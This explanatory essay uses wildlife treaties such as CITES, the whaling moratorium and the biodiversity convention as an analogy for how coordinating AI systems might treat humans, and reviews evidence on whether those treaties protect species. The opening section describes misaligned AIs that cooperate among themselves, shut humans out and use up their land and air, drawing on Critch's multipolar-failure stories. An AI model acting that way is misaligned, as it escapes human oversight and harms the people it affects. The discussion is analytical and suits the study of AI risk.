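# What wildlife treaties suggest about how coordinating AIs would treat humans

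## What is the argument from wildlife treaties?

Wildlife treaties are agreements in which states limit what they and their citizens may do to wild animals and plants. Three of the best known cover the international trade in endangered species, commercial whaling, and biological diversity as a whole. The animals and plants have no part in making them. Some people who debate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think humans could end up in a similar position. If AI systems one day hold most of the world's power and settle their affairs by agreement, humans might live under rules made by others, as whales do now. The comparison alarms some people and comforts others, since humans hunted whales close to extinction but also agreed to stop.

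### Three agreements

States negotiated the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) in 1973, and it took effect in 1975. It now has 185 parties (states that are bound by the treaty and may vote under it) and covers some 40,900 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026). The parties use permits to control international trade. They forbid nearly all commercial trade in species that face extinction, and allow trade in most other covered species as long as it does not endanger the species' survival.

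The International Whaling Commission, which dates from 1946 and has 89 member governments, adopted the whaling moratorium in 1982. Its members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set the limit on commercial catches at zero from the 1985/86 season onward (EBSCO, *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*). Separate rules cover subsistence whaling by indigenous peoples.

The Convention on Biological Diversity came out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and nearly every government has joined it. The *Text of the Convention* sets three goals: to conserve biological diversity, to use its components sustainably, and to share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. The convention works through national plans and common targets (currently 23, due by 2030) and has no general ban like the one on whaling.

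### Whales and what they are worth

All three agreements affect whales. UC Davis Library's *CITES-Listed Species* notes that CITES lists whales, dolphins and porpoises together as a whole group. A whale is an *unrepresented being* because the agreements affect its interests, but it has no vote, veto or bargaining power in them. It has nothing to offer the whalers and no way to threaten them. *Coordination* is the ability of several powers to make joint decisions and keep to them. The members of the whaling commission coordinate when they agree on a catch limit and their fleets respect it, whether the limit is zero or ten thousand.

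The argument also depends on what it means to value a whale, and economists and philosophers distinguish several kinds of value. *Use value* is what the whale is worth to people as food, goods, income or a service. It includes the value of meat and oil, and the fare a tourist pays to watch a humpback from a boat. *Existence value* is what people would give up so that whales go on existing, though they never use them. Someone in a landlocked country who will never see a whale, but would pay a little more tax to keep them in the sea, places existence value on them. *Intrinsic value* is the value a whale has in itself, whether or not anyone values it.

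These kinds of value lead to different policies. Someone who cares only about whale meat wants a stock big enough to hunt every year, and doesn't object to the death of any one animal. Someone who cares about the existence of whales wants the species to survive, which may take far fewer whales than the ocean once held. Intrinsic value, unlike the other two, doesn't depend on people's preferences, so it affects politics only once somebody recognises it. The preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity lists the "intrinsic value" of biological diversity before its economic, scientific and aesthetic values. A few lines later, the parties reaffirm their sovereign rights over their own biological resources.

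### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. States have coordinated strongly on wildlife.
2. Their agreements protect species only as far as people value them.
3. Elsewhere, wild animals and plants go on losing their habitat.
4. Humans would stand to coordinating AIs as wildlife stands to states.

Therefore, coordination among AIs would protect humans only as far as the AIs value them.

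There is a fair amount of evidence for the first premise. The whaling moratorium has lasted forty years, and most of the world's nations have stopped whaling (Mongabay, *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40*, 2026). It survived another challenge in the autumn of 2026, when Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. The resolution was dropped on the last day of the meeting (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). CITES also brings together governments that agree on little else. At its conference in late 2025, which 165 of the 185 parties attended, Iran and the United States both voted to regulate the trade in a genus of frogs, according to *Beastly Christmas!* (2025), a press release from the French conservation group Robin des Bois.

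But coordination also means keeping to decisions, and the record on that is patchier. A party can often exempt itself from a rule by lodging a formal objection or reservation, an *opt-out*. Norway objected to the moratorium and went on whaling. Iceland relies on a reservation whose validity other members dispute. Japan hunted whales under the heading of scientific research until it left the commission in 2019, as Digital Journal recounts, and then resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), which campaigns against whaling, put the three countries' total catch since 1986 at 38,539 whales. CITES has no enforcement power of its own and also permits reservations. By the Congressional Research Service's count, Japan had 32 in May 2025, Iceland 23 and Norway 11, all for marine species. These opt-outs count somewhat against the first premise, but they fit the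 second rather well, since all three countries have large fishing industries and have opted out of rules on the part of nature they earn a living from.

The second premise draws on what the agreements are for. The goal of CITES, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES 101* (2024), is "to facilitate legal, biologically sustainable trade, whenever possible", and about 97% of listed species are in the appendix that allows commercial trade under permit. The whaling commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, which contains the moratorium, set future commercial catches at zero but also allowed whalers to take up to 7,072 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere during the 1982/83 season. Governments coordinated on both limits, so the outcome for minke whales depended on what those governments wanted, and many of them had come to want something other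 than meat and oil. When Norway and Iceland pressed for a return to hunting in 1992, the British fisheries minister, John Gummer, objected in moral terms, replying that the world would not risk going back to "the barbarity of the past" (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

This premise cannot be tested if every act of protection counts as proof that people valued the species and every failure to protect counts as proof that they did not. It needs a measure of value that is independent of the protection it is supposed to explain, such as what people pay, how they answer surveys, or which animals they find attractive. It also needs to specify whose values count. The seven states that voted against the 1982 whaling moratorium all had whaling industries, and most of the states that outvoted them had none. Some governments valued whales alive and others valued them dead, so the outcome depended partly on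 the commission's voting rule.

The most recent official evidence for the third premise is a progress review by the parties to the biodiversity convention, published just before their October 2026 conference in Yerevan. It found the world off track to meet the 23 targets by 2030, as the convention's secretariat acknowledged in *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). This evidence is indirect, because a country can miss a target for finance or for restoring land without clearing any more forest. Still, neither of the other two agreements could prevent such clearing. CITES permits cover specimens that cross a border, so a government that lets farmers turn a forest into pasture breaks no CITES rule, even if a listed parrot nests there. The moratorium covers the commercial killing of whales, but not the shipping lanes, fishing nets and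 warming water they live among.

Premises 1 and 3 therefore rest largely on different treaties. States coordinate strongly on trade and hunting, but habitat falls mainly to the biodiversity convention, where coordination is weakest. Varshney (2026) writes in *CBD COP17* that the convention's parties are "better at setting targets than at meeting them". Someone who believes in the benefits of coordination can reply that habitat disappears because states have not coordinated on it, and that powers better at keeping their agreements would have saved it. A defender of the argument has to show that habitat disappears because states care too little about wildlife, and that states which cared more would have found a way to cooperate.

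### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The conclusion is conditional on how much the AIs value humans. By the same reasoning, AIs that valued humans a great deal would protect them well. People tend to present two different claims as this conclusion, and the two need different support.

The weak conclusion is that coordination alone does not ensure protection. A single clear case of coordination without protection is enough to support it. The minke quota of 1982/83 is one such case, since governments met and agreed on a number of whales to be killed.

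The strong conclusion is that humans would lose their habitat, meaning the land, water and air they live on. This requires premise 3 and two further assumptions: that the AIs would want those resources for something else, and that they would value humans no more than people value ordinary wildlife, meaning species with no campaign to protect them and no commercial value. The treaties provide no evidence for or against either assumption. The human species could survive this loss, just as a small reserve can remain after most of a forest is gone, but most people would still regard the outcome as a catastrophe.

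### The hopes it is meant to answer

One hope is that AIs able to cooperate would avoid wrecking the Earth. It grows out of a reasonable worry about competition. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out though no single person or machine causes it. In the main one, companies hand their management over to software because those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies end up trading mostly with one another, and eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not. Critch traces the disaster to competitive pressure, and one of his remedies is to make such companies deal with each other more cooperatively. The hope goes a step further than this remedy, because it assumes that AIs that are very good at cooperating would solve the problem by themselves.

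Critch does not take that step. He also wants the machines to have strong preferences against human extinction, and regards the two remedies as complementary and arguably both necessary. One of his stories shows why. Three software organisations that run without human managers begin to cover the planet with factories that build more factories. To avoid a conflict, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Each then fills its sector, and humans die out just as they do in the other versions. The story is fiction, and the agreement is shallow, since all three organisations keep fortifying themselves against a future war. But it has exactly the structure of the weak conclusion, because the agreement settles a quarrel among those who made it, and humans were never part of that quarrel.

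The other hope is that the AIs would want to keep humans as conservationists keep species. Elon Musk made a version of this case in 2023 when he announced plans for an AI that would seek to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to destroy humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. People could hunt down all the chimpanzees, he said, but are glad that they exist and "aspire to protect their habitats", as Man of Many quoted him. In an earlier interview, which Axios published under the title *Elon Musk*, he had drawn the opposite lesson from chimpanzees, saying that once humans became much cleverer than other primates, they pushed them into "a very small habitat". Both remarks are accurate about chimpanzees. People do value their existence, and so far this has secured them some protected forest but not the range they once had. Eliezer Yudkowsky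 and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, reply to the conservation hope in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that people preserve the parts of nature they find interesting, beautiful or otherwise valuable, which restates premise 2.

The weak conclusion is enough to defeat the hope about cooperation. It does not count against the hope about conservation, because anyone who holds that hope already accepts that how AIs treat humans depends entirely on what the AIs value, and expects them to value humans.

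### Where the argument is most exposed

Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. The other three concern things that states have done, and better evidence could settle them. The fourth concerns a relation that does not yet exist, between humans and AIs much more powerful than today's, and humans differ considerably from whales. Humans build AI systems and try, with imperfect methods, to shape their aims, whereas whales had no part in building the whaling fleet or choosing what its captains wanted. Humans can also negotiate, own property, write laws and sign agreements, so they need not go unrepresented. And if each AI faithfully served the people it worked for, a bargain among AIs would in effect be a bargain among people, who would be unlikely to agree to use up the oxygen they need. The premise therefore assumes *misaligned* AIs, whose aims differ from those their makers intended.

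The argument's defenders answer that these advantages last only as long as human power does. Yudkowsky holds that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, would cooperate with each other and leave humans out. In Critch's stories, people gradually lose control while they still have company boards, courts and governments, which are of little use.

The comparison may also be too optimistic about how AIs would treat humans. The delegates who voted for the moratorium were animals themselves, and many of their citizens enjoyed whales for reasons that probably have a long evolutionary history. An AI might have no such feeling for humans. Or it might have acquired one from the human writing it was trained on, in which case the comparison could be too pessimistic. A critic who rejects premise 4 still has to say which of these errors the comparison makes.

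## Who speaks for wildlife in these treaties, and does a voice help?

Wild animals cannot attend a negotiation, but people can attend on their behalf. A being whose fate is being decided may have a vote, a spokesman with a recognised right to argue for it, or no voice at all, in which case its interests count only if the voters happen to share them. The argument from wildlife treaties assumes that animals get only as much protection as the parties care to give. If spokesmen regularly won protection that the parties were not inclined to grant, that would seriously weaken the argument.

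### Whose interests the treaties name

Many of the governments that signed the whaling convention in 1946 had whaling fleets, and in its preamble they said they wanted to conserve whale stocks and "thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The preamble describes whales as natural resources to be kept for future generations of people, and gives larger catches as a reason for wanting larger stocks. Under Article V, anyone who changes the rules on whaling must consider the interests of the industry and of the consumers of whale products, but no article requires them to consider the interests of whales.

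CITES, drafted 27 years later, has a warmer preamble. It calls wild animals and plants "beautiful" and irreplaceable, and lists their aesthetic, scientific, cultural, recreational and economic value, which is all value to people. It adds that peoples and states are the best protectors of "their own" wildlife. One rule in the treaty does concern the animal itself, though it applies after someone has caught and sold it. Before officials permit the export of a live animal, they must be satisfied that its journey will involve as little risk of injury or cruel treatment as possible.

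The biodiversity convention's preamble puts intrinsic value first, but the articles that follow are about ownership. Article 3 gives states "the sovereign right to exploit their own resources", limited by a duty not to damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state. Article 15 lets national governments decide who has access to genetic resources. So a beetle in a national forest has intrinsic value under the preamble but is part of the country's resources under the articles. Nothing in the convention allows anyone to bring a complaint on the beetle's behalf.

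The whaling convention seems to have protected wildlife better than the biodiversity convention, even though its preamble is less kind to animals. The whaling commission's members banned commercial whaling without ever rewriting the 1946 preamble. Japan argued for years that the ban betrayed the preamble's "orderly development" clause, but didn't persuade the majority. Meanwhile, the governments that acknowledged wildlife's intrinsic value in the biodiversity convention are missing their targets. The comparison is rough, because closing down a small industry is much easier than changing how whole countries use their land. But it gives little reason to think that kinder words in a treaty, by themselves, do much for the animals.

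### Votes and observers

Only states vote in these bodies, and each member of the whaling commission has one vote. A simple majority settles ordinary business, but changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 that meant 24 votes out of 32, and the moratorium received 25. Lifting it would also take three-quarters, so any group with more than a quarter of the votes can keep it in place. The rule that protected the whaling nations from a hostile majority before 1982 now protects the whales, though nobody designed it to do that.

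CITES parties need a two-thirds majority of those voting to add a species to either of the two main appendices or move it between them. (In both bodies, a government that loses the vote may still be able to opt out.) The parties to the biodiversity convention have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they work by consensus, where a decision passes if no party formally objects. They do vote on some things. At Yerevan they voted to hold their next conference in Quito, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

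In an analysis for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Fernández (2026) describes how consensus worked there. After ministers consulted behind closed doors, the Armenian presidency put forward compromise texts and adopted them to applause when nobody objected. This procedure favours whichever party wants the least. The compromise left out proposed language on reforming the world's economic and financial systems. Civil-society groups had published a report at the conference on how these systems drive biodiversity loss, so the omission can't be because nobody had raised the issue.

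Such groups attend as observers. CITES admits any qualified organisation unless a third of the parties present object, though a national group also needs its own government's approval. Its observers may take part but not vote. The biodiversity convention has a similar threshold. The whaling commission has more than a hundred accredited observers (International Whaling Commission, 2025). Not all observers want the same thing for the animals. Safari Club International, which represents trophy hunters, attends CITES meetings and argues that hunting pays for conservation. A species can therefore have several representatives who contradict each other, and it cannot dismiss those who are wrong.

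A representative for wildlife can also sit on a body that has no authority over the main threat. The International Whaling Commission acknowledges that the biggest threats to whales and dolphins are outside its authority. The main one is accidental capture in fishing gear, and the commission can't give orders to fishing fleets. It has instead trained more than 1,700 people from 43 countries to respond when a whale is tangled in a net. Giving whales a vote in the commission would not get the nets removed.

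### Guardians in court

The American law professor Christopher Stone proposed a stronger kind of spokesman in his 1972 article *Should Trees Have Standing?* At the time, if a factory polluted a stream, the right to sue belonged to a landowner downstream. The court measured the harm by the landowner's losses, and the landowner kept the money. If the landowner preferred to settle, the stream stayed dirty. Stone argued that the stream should hold rights itself, meaning that someone could sue in its name, the court would count the damage to the stream, and any remedy would go to the stream. A guardian would act for it, as guardians already do for small children. Stone answered the objection that nobody can know what a natural object wants by arguing that it is easier to tell when a lawn needs water than what a corporation wants, and lawyers speak for corporations every day.

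Stone hoped to influence a case then before the US Supreme Court, in which the Sierra Club, a conservation group, was trying to stop Disney from building a ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in California. Justice William Douglas took up Stone's idea in a dissent, but the club lost 4 to 3 because it had not claimed that the resort would harm its own members. The resort was still never built. The club kept fighting, the project stalled, and in 1978 Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park. Determined and well-connected supporters were enough to protect the valley, even though it had no legal standing.

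Ecuador has come closest to putting Stone's proposal into practice. Its 2008 constitution gives rights to nature and lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce them. Los Cedros is a cloud forest in the north-west of the country, home to the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey. The state mining company and a Canadian partner held concessions over about two-thirds of it and had begun to explore for metals. The local municipality went to court, and in November 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the permits violated the rights of nature and banned all mining in the forest. The forest is still there, and the case is a clear success for the rights of nature because the ruling stopped exploration that was already permitted and under way.

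The same constitution did not protect the Cordillera del Cóndor, a mountain range in the south-east. In 2013 judges rejected a suit brought in nature's name against Mirador, a huge copper mine, and production began there in 2019. Mirador mattered far more to the government's economic plans than Los Cedros. Nature's rights in Ecuador also last only as long as Ecuadorians keep them in the constitution. In November 2025 voters rejected President Daniel Noboa's proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have dropped those rights.

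New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The law was part of a settlement that ended a claim the river's Māori tribes had been pressing since the 1870s. Two people speak for the river, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, and officials who make decisions about the river have to take its new status into account. The state transferred its share of the riverbed to the river and paid NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health. But parliament left existing water rights unchanged. A hydroelectric scheme has diverted water from the headwaters since the 1970s, and its permits run until 2039. So far the law has changed who takes part in decisions about the river more than it has changed the flow.

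In March 2024 the Māori king, Tūheitia, and traditional leaders from the Cook Islands and elsewhere in Polynesia signed a declaration that whales are legal persons with a right to move freely, to thrive and to live in a healthy ocean. Its organisers hoped governments would turn it into law, but on its own it binds no state, and a captain whose ship hits a whale has the same legal liability as before.

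A guardian's title seems to matter much less than whether anyone has to obey the guardian. At Los Cedros, a court had the power to cancel permits and used it. The Whanganui's guardians have influence over future decisions but little over past ones. The whales' advocates can only persuade. In each case where something changed, people had first done the political work of getting a constitution written, a claim settled or a park created. They valued the forest, the river or the valley, as the second premise of the argument would predict.

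### Indigenous peoples under the biodiversity convention

Indigenous peoples are the best human test of how much a voice without a vote helps, because they can say what they want, while people have to guess what trees and whales want. The biodiversity convention affects the land Indigenous peoples live on, and its parties are governments with which they are often in dispute.

In Article 8(j) of the convention, each government agreed to respect and preserve the knowledge and practices of Indigenous and local communities that help conservation. It also agreed to promote their wider use with the approval of the people who hold them, and to encourage fair sharing of the benefits. Each government's commitments are "subject to its national legislation". The article covers knowledge and practices rather than land, so a government could record a community's knowledge of medicinal plants and still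 license a mine where the plants grow.

Indigenous organisations formed a joint forum in 1996 to take part in the convention's work, and two years later the parties set up a working group on Article 8(j). The group met twelve times and produced more than 70 recommendations, as Tsioumanis, Hovden and colleagues (2025) report in *Summary of the 27th Meeting of the Subsidiary Body*. At the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties replaced the group with a permanent body. Down To Earth's *Panama meetings* describes this body as the first of its kind under any international environmental agreement. Bixcul (2025), in *A Historic Step for Indigenous Peoples*, describes it as the outcome of more than 25 years of work. It was also a last-minute compromise, since the governments created it while they were still deadlocked over how it should operate.

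They were no closer when it first met, in Panama City in October 2025. Gunn-Britt Retter, representing the Arctic region, chaired the meeting with a Colombian official. Six other Indigenous and community representatives served as "friends" of the bureau, the committee that runs the meeting. Russia insisted that they could not be bureau members or have any decision-making power. Other governments, including Norway, India, Brazil and the members of the European Union, stressed less bluntly that the process must stay "Party-led". Delegates sent the draft rules on to Yerevan with the whole text in square brackets, which is how negotiators mark wording they have not agreed. They also bracketed a paragraph that would have treated Indigenous territories as a separate category from protected areas. Tsioumanis and colleagues quote a participant who saw in such disputes a reluctance "to move beyond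 state-centered paradigms".

At Yerevan a year later the parties agreed on the rules and named them the Sevan Guidelines. The body allows Indigenous peoples and local communities to advise governments, draft decision texts and do tasks such as writing guidelines, according to Mongabay's *Indigenous peoples and local communities solidify decision-making powers at COP17* (2026). The hardest question was who should represent them. Some delegates wanted representatives from the UN's five regional groups of countries. Others wanted to keep the seven sociocultural regions that Indigenous peoples use. The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, so they don't fit into any one regional group. If governments control how representatives are chosen, the representatives may end up answering to the governments they are supposed to criticise. The compromise does not explicitly recognise the seven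 regions, according to Goodlede's summary of the Mongabay report, though Indigenous negotiators believe it gives them a basis for using their own systems of governance.

Armenians displaced from Artsakh, also known as Nagorno-Karabakh, did not get even that far at Yerevan. They protested on the steps of the conference to draw attention to what they regard as their Indigenous identity and their right to return home. PAN.am's *COP17 approves operating rules for Indigenous Peoples body* reported that the organisers refused to give their associations a pavilion. Somebody has to decide which groups get a voice, and in this case the hosts did.

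The people the result was meant for disagree sharply about it. Jennifer Corpuz, who negotiated for the Indigenous forum, celebrated it as historic. Eirik Larsen, who heads the Saami Council's human rights unit, told the Swedish newspaper Syre that the negotiations had looked to him like a coordinated attack on the special legal status of Indigenous peoples (Westerlund (2026), in *Var COP17 ett historiskt genombrott för urfolk*). The two views are compatible, because a body can become permanent in the same negotiation in which governments try to narrow the rights of the people who sit on it.

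The gains are almost entirely procedural. A permanent body is harder to get rid of than a working group. The right to draft also helps, because negotiators tend to argue about the text in front of them. But every draft still goes to the parties, and any of them can hold it up because decisions require consensus. The parties also agreed in Cali on a fund to pay communities for genetic resources derived from nature, but two years later it is nearly empty, Carbon Brief reports.

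### Voice or pressure

It is hard to separate what Indigenous peoples gained by speaking from what they gained because governments had reasons to listen. Persistence surely helped. For almost thirty years the same organisations came to the meetings, learned the procedures and offered wording, and by 2024 a permanent body must have seemed a small step to many governments. In 2022 the parties had already written Indigenous territories and rights into their target of conserving 30% of land and sea by 2030.

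But there was also pressure. Governments need the cooperation of people who live in the forests they have promised to conserve, and researchers and companies want knowledge that those people can withhold. In several countries, politicians have to take Indigenous voters and movements into account. The breakthrough came at a conference in Colombia, whose government championed it. Supporters still have to defend the seat. Just before Yerevan, the Rights and Resources Initiative, a coalition that works on community land rights, was leading a campaign to stop the conference from reversing Indigenous rights (Common Dreams' *You Cannot Protect Nature by Rolling Back Indigenous Rights* (2026)).

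At the UN climate talks in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, Brazil's Indigenous movement had no seat at the negotiating table and relied on marches and its own policy proposals, as Eco-Business' *‘COP30 is not over’* describes. Members of the Munduruku people blocked the main entrance one morning, and three days later the Brazilian government announced that it was recognising ten Indigenous territories. The blockade wasn't the only cause, since those claims had been under review for years and a government hosting the world's press had its own reasons to act. Still, people without a seat obtained land during those two weeks, while nearly three decades of participation in the biodiversity convention had produced mostly rules and recommendations. Pressure on a national government perhaps worked better because national governments have the power to grant land.

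In none of these cases did a spokesman win protection without powerful backing. The second premise therefore holds, but it should be widened to say that parties protect what they value and also what it would hurt them to ignore. For whales and cloud forests the two are nearly the same, because any pressure on their behalf has to come from humans who care about them. Indigenous peoples can apply pressure of their own, even where governments care little for them. Humans dealing with powerful AIs would be in the position of Indigenous peoples only as long as they had something the AIs needed or feared to lose. After that they would depend on spokesmen, as whales do.

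## Does the wildlife trade convention help the species it lists?

CITES offers the best chance to check whether an agreement among states affects wild animals, because biologists counted many of the animals before and after the parties acted. On average, listing seems to help, but the gain takes well over a decade to appear and shows up mainly in countries that have put the rules into law.

### From proposal to permit

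Under Article XV of CITES (1973), any party may propose a change to the two main appendices. A party can propose a species that doesn't live in its territory. The text has to reach the Secretariat, the convention's permanent office, at least 150 days before the next conference. The Secretariat consults the other parties, and at least 30 days before the conference it sends out their responses and its own recommendation.

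A species qualifies for Appendix I if it is at high risk of extinction and international trade affects it or may do so. The risk is high when a population is small, confined to a small area or falling steeply. Appendix II is for species that could reach the same condition if trade were unregulated, and for look-alikes, which a customs officer could mistake for a listed species. Most listed species are look-alikes, including some 28,000 orchids, as Challender and colleagues note in *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* (2025). Under CITES's *Criteria for amendment of Appendices I and II*, parties should rely on sound science and take a precautionary approach where the evidence is uncertain.

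The proposal then needs a two-thirds majority at the conference. Appendix I bans commercial trade in specimens taken from the wild, while Appendix II allows it under permit. Before a government issues an export permit, its scientific authority must find that the export will not harm the species' survival, and its management authority must check that the exporter obtained the specimen legally.

After the vote, a listing depends on national governments to enforce it. Each party has to ban trade that breaks the rules, punish offenders and confiscate their goods. A party that dislikes a listing can enter a reservation, and the others then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species. If a party fails to pass the necessary laws, the convention's Standing Committee, an elected group of parties, can recommend that the others suspend commercial trade with it in listed species. Suspensions don't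 always work. Djibouti and Liberia have both faced them over their laws, which still fell short in late 2023, according to Challender and colleagues.

### What happens to populations after listing

A simple comparison of listed and unlisted species would make CITES look harmful, because parties tend to list species that are already threatened. The economists Heid and Márquez-Ramos tried to avoid this bias in a 2020 working paper, *Wildlife Trade Policy and the Decline of Wildlife*. They revised and expanded it as *International Environmental Agreements and Imperfect Enforcement* (2022), which a journal published in 2023.

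The enlarged study uses the Living Planet Index, a database of wildlife counts, and covers 11,054 populations of 3,457 vertebrate species in 185 countries between 1950 and 2015. A population here means one species in one place, such as the Cape vultures of Namibia, which have counts for 1975, 1980, 1990 and 2000. Some researchers counted individuals, others breeding pairs or kilograms of fish. The basic model is

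ln N = population effect + year effect + β × listed + error

where N is the size of a population in a given year, and "listed" is 1 if the species is in Appendix I or II that year and 0 if it is not. The population effect absorbs everything about a population that stays the same, including the unit of counting and the fact that some species were always rarer than others. So the model compares each population with its own past. The year effect removes changes that affected listed and unlisted species alike.

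The remaining term, β, is the change associated with listing. Heid and Márquez-Ramos estimated it at 0.184, which means that populations were about 20% larger after listing than the model would otherwise predict. The margin of error is fairly wide, from roughly 5% to 38%.

This method works only if listed and unlisted species would have followed similar paths without CITES. Before 1975, when the treaty took effect, their trends were almost identical. A harder problem is that parties may list a species because it has recently begun to decline. If the decline continues after listing, the model will make CITES look less effective than it is. But a species listed at its lowest point might have recovered anyway, which would make CITES look more effective than it is.

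To deal with this, the two economists matched listed species with unlisted ones that had similar characteristics, including extinction risk. In this much smaller sample, the overall gain shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but the gains in countries with good laws, high incomes or little corruption remained. The evidence for the 20% average is therefore weaker than the evidence that a listing's effect depends on the country.

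CITES grades countries by whether their laws meet four basic requirements, such as penalties for illegal trade. The estimates imply a gain of about 30% in member countries that meet all four, and no reliable gain in the other members, apart from some large animals. The grades measure which laws a country has passed, not how many smugglers it catches. Countries with good laws also tend to be rich and have little corruption, and the data cannot separate the effects of the three. Rich countries can pay for more inspectors, but their citizens are also willing to spend more on conservation. Listing may therefore work best where governments are most capable, or where people care most about wildlife.

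The gains also come slowly. Across all countries, populations showed no clear increase until 16 to 20 years after listing. In countries with little corruption, a clear increase appeared after 11 to 15 years. For species listed for more than 20 years, the increase reached about 50% and came from populations in countries with strong enforcement.

The two versions of the study differ somewhat on whether bans work better than permits. In the working paper, Heid and Márquez-Ramos concluded that both help, but permits help sooner. They also examined bans that countries imposed on trade in wild birds because of bird flu. Bird populations grew after these bans, while populations of other animals showed no change. This is useful evidence because the bans had nothing to do with how rare the birds were.

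In the later version, populations grew by similar amounts under Appendix I bans and Appendix II permits. The increase was detectable after 6 to 10 years with permits and 16 to 20 years with bans. But when Heid and Márquez-Ramos left out 46 species and subspecies that had appeared in both appendices, including the tiger and the African elephant, the estimate for bans became too imprecise to show much. They concluded that governments should argue less about bans and permits and work more on enforcement.

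### Why many listed species still decline

Challender and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They looked for evidence on each step by which CITES is supposed to work, from passing a law to catching offenders to the recovery of a species. In 2023 only 60% of parties had laws that met the basic requirements, up about nine percentage points in twenty years. Of 66 parties that reported on their resources, two-thirds had at least one authority without enough money to work properly. In a survey of 197 hunters, officials and others in Nigeria, 82 did not know that the country belonged to CITES.

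Even good laws can fail if people think they are unfair. After South Africa banned domestic trade in rhino horn in 2009, some rhino owners, professional hunters and conservation officials took part in poaching. Restrictions can also shift hunting to other species. As the parties to the convention listed one turtle species after another, illegal collectors turned to turtles not yet listed.

Listed species are doing poorly. Of those assessed for the Red List, the main international inventory of extinction risk, 46% are declining, 20% are stable and 2% are increasing. This is partly because parties choose species that are already in danger. But many species have been in Appendix I for decades, and 78% of all Appendix I species are still globally threatened.

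Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. If a herd of 1,000 antelope shrinks to 600 with a listing but would have shrunk to 500 without one, the listing has made the herd 20% larger than it would have been. Heid and Márquez-Ramos measured this kind of effect. The herd has still lost 40% of its animals, so the Red List would record it as declining. The two studies also agree about weak enforcement, since Heid and Márquez-Ramos found little benefit where the laws are poor, and Challender and colleagues show how common poor laws are.

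They disagree more directly about how much credit CITES deserves. Challender and colleagues object that the populations may have grown because of listing combined with other conservation work, such as new reserves or projects that give local people an income from wildlife. Heid and Márquez-Ramos tried to account for national protection laws, but their measure missed any law that a country had not reported to CITES. Their study is good evidence that listing helps some animals, but it covers only vertebrates, and more than four-fifths of listed species are plants.

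### The wait for a listing

Delays in listing a species postpone any benefit to it. Heid and Márquez-Ramos report that Frank and Wilcove (2019), in *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species*, found that the parties took more than ten years on average to list a species after the Red List had identified trade as a threat to it. Populations then take 16 to 20 years to show a clear increase, so a species identified as threatened by trade in 2000 might be measurably better off between 2026 and 2030. Traders can also anticipate a listing, and there is evidence that they buy more in the year before it takes effect.

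Many species threatened by international trade may still be unlisted. Challender and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that such trade probably threatens at least 2,211 species, some of which the parties have already listed. At their conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, the parties added 77 species, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). They also delayed some of the listings. Protection for gulper sharks and four kinds of water frog, for example, begins only after 18 months, so governments have time to prepare, but traders can also keep selling until then.

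More money would help with the backlog, since people have to review the evidence and draft the proposals. The convention's committee chairs warned at Samarkand that its workload had reached a "breaking point". The parties voted 68 to 19, with 11 abstentions, to raise the budget by 6.98%, which roughly matches inflation. The Secretariat's work programme for 2026 will cost about $6.6 million, a small sum for 185 parties to share.

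### The ivory ban

The African elephant has been through almost every stage of this procedure. The parties put it in Appendix II in 1977, which let countries export ivory under permit. Poaching continued on a huge scale, and the number of elephants roughly halved in the 1980s. In October 1989 the parties voted to move the species to Appendix I, which banned international commercial trade in ivory from January 1990.

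The parties soon made exceptions to the ban. Southern African countries with large, well-guarded herds argued that they were suffering for other countries' failures. The parties moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II in 1997, and those of South Africa in 2000, under conditions that still rule out regular ivory exports. They also allowed two special sales from government stockpiles, to Japan in 1999 and to China and Japan in 2008.

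The case for such sales is that legal ivory could satisfy buyers and pay for rangers. A ban removes the legal export value of ivory, and so one reason for people to tolerate elephants that trample their crops. The danger is that a legal sale makes ivory respectable to buy and helps smugglers pass off new tusks as old stock. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, studied illegal killings in 38 countries and found that poaching increased after the 2008 sale. But this was only one sale, and Chinese incomes were rising quickly at the time, so it may not account for the whole increase.

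The sale still influences votes. At Samarkand, Namibia asked to sell its registered stock of raw ivory and promised to spend the proceeds on conservation. Botswana, Japan and China supported it. Kenya, Senegal, the European Union and many others objected that legal sales would stimulate demand and endanger elephants in countries less able to guard them. The proposal failed, with 22 votes for, 81 against and 14 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

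Shops can still sell ivory in any country that allows it. Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Niger and Senegal proposed stronger action to close these markets. Japan, New Zealand and others replied that CITES has no authority over trade within a country, and the proposal failed. Countries with open markets only have to report what they are doing to close them.

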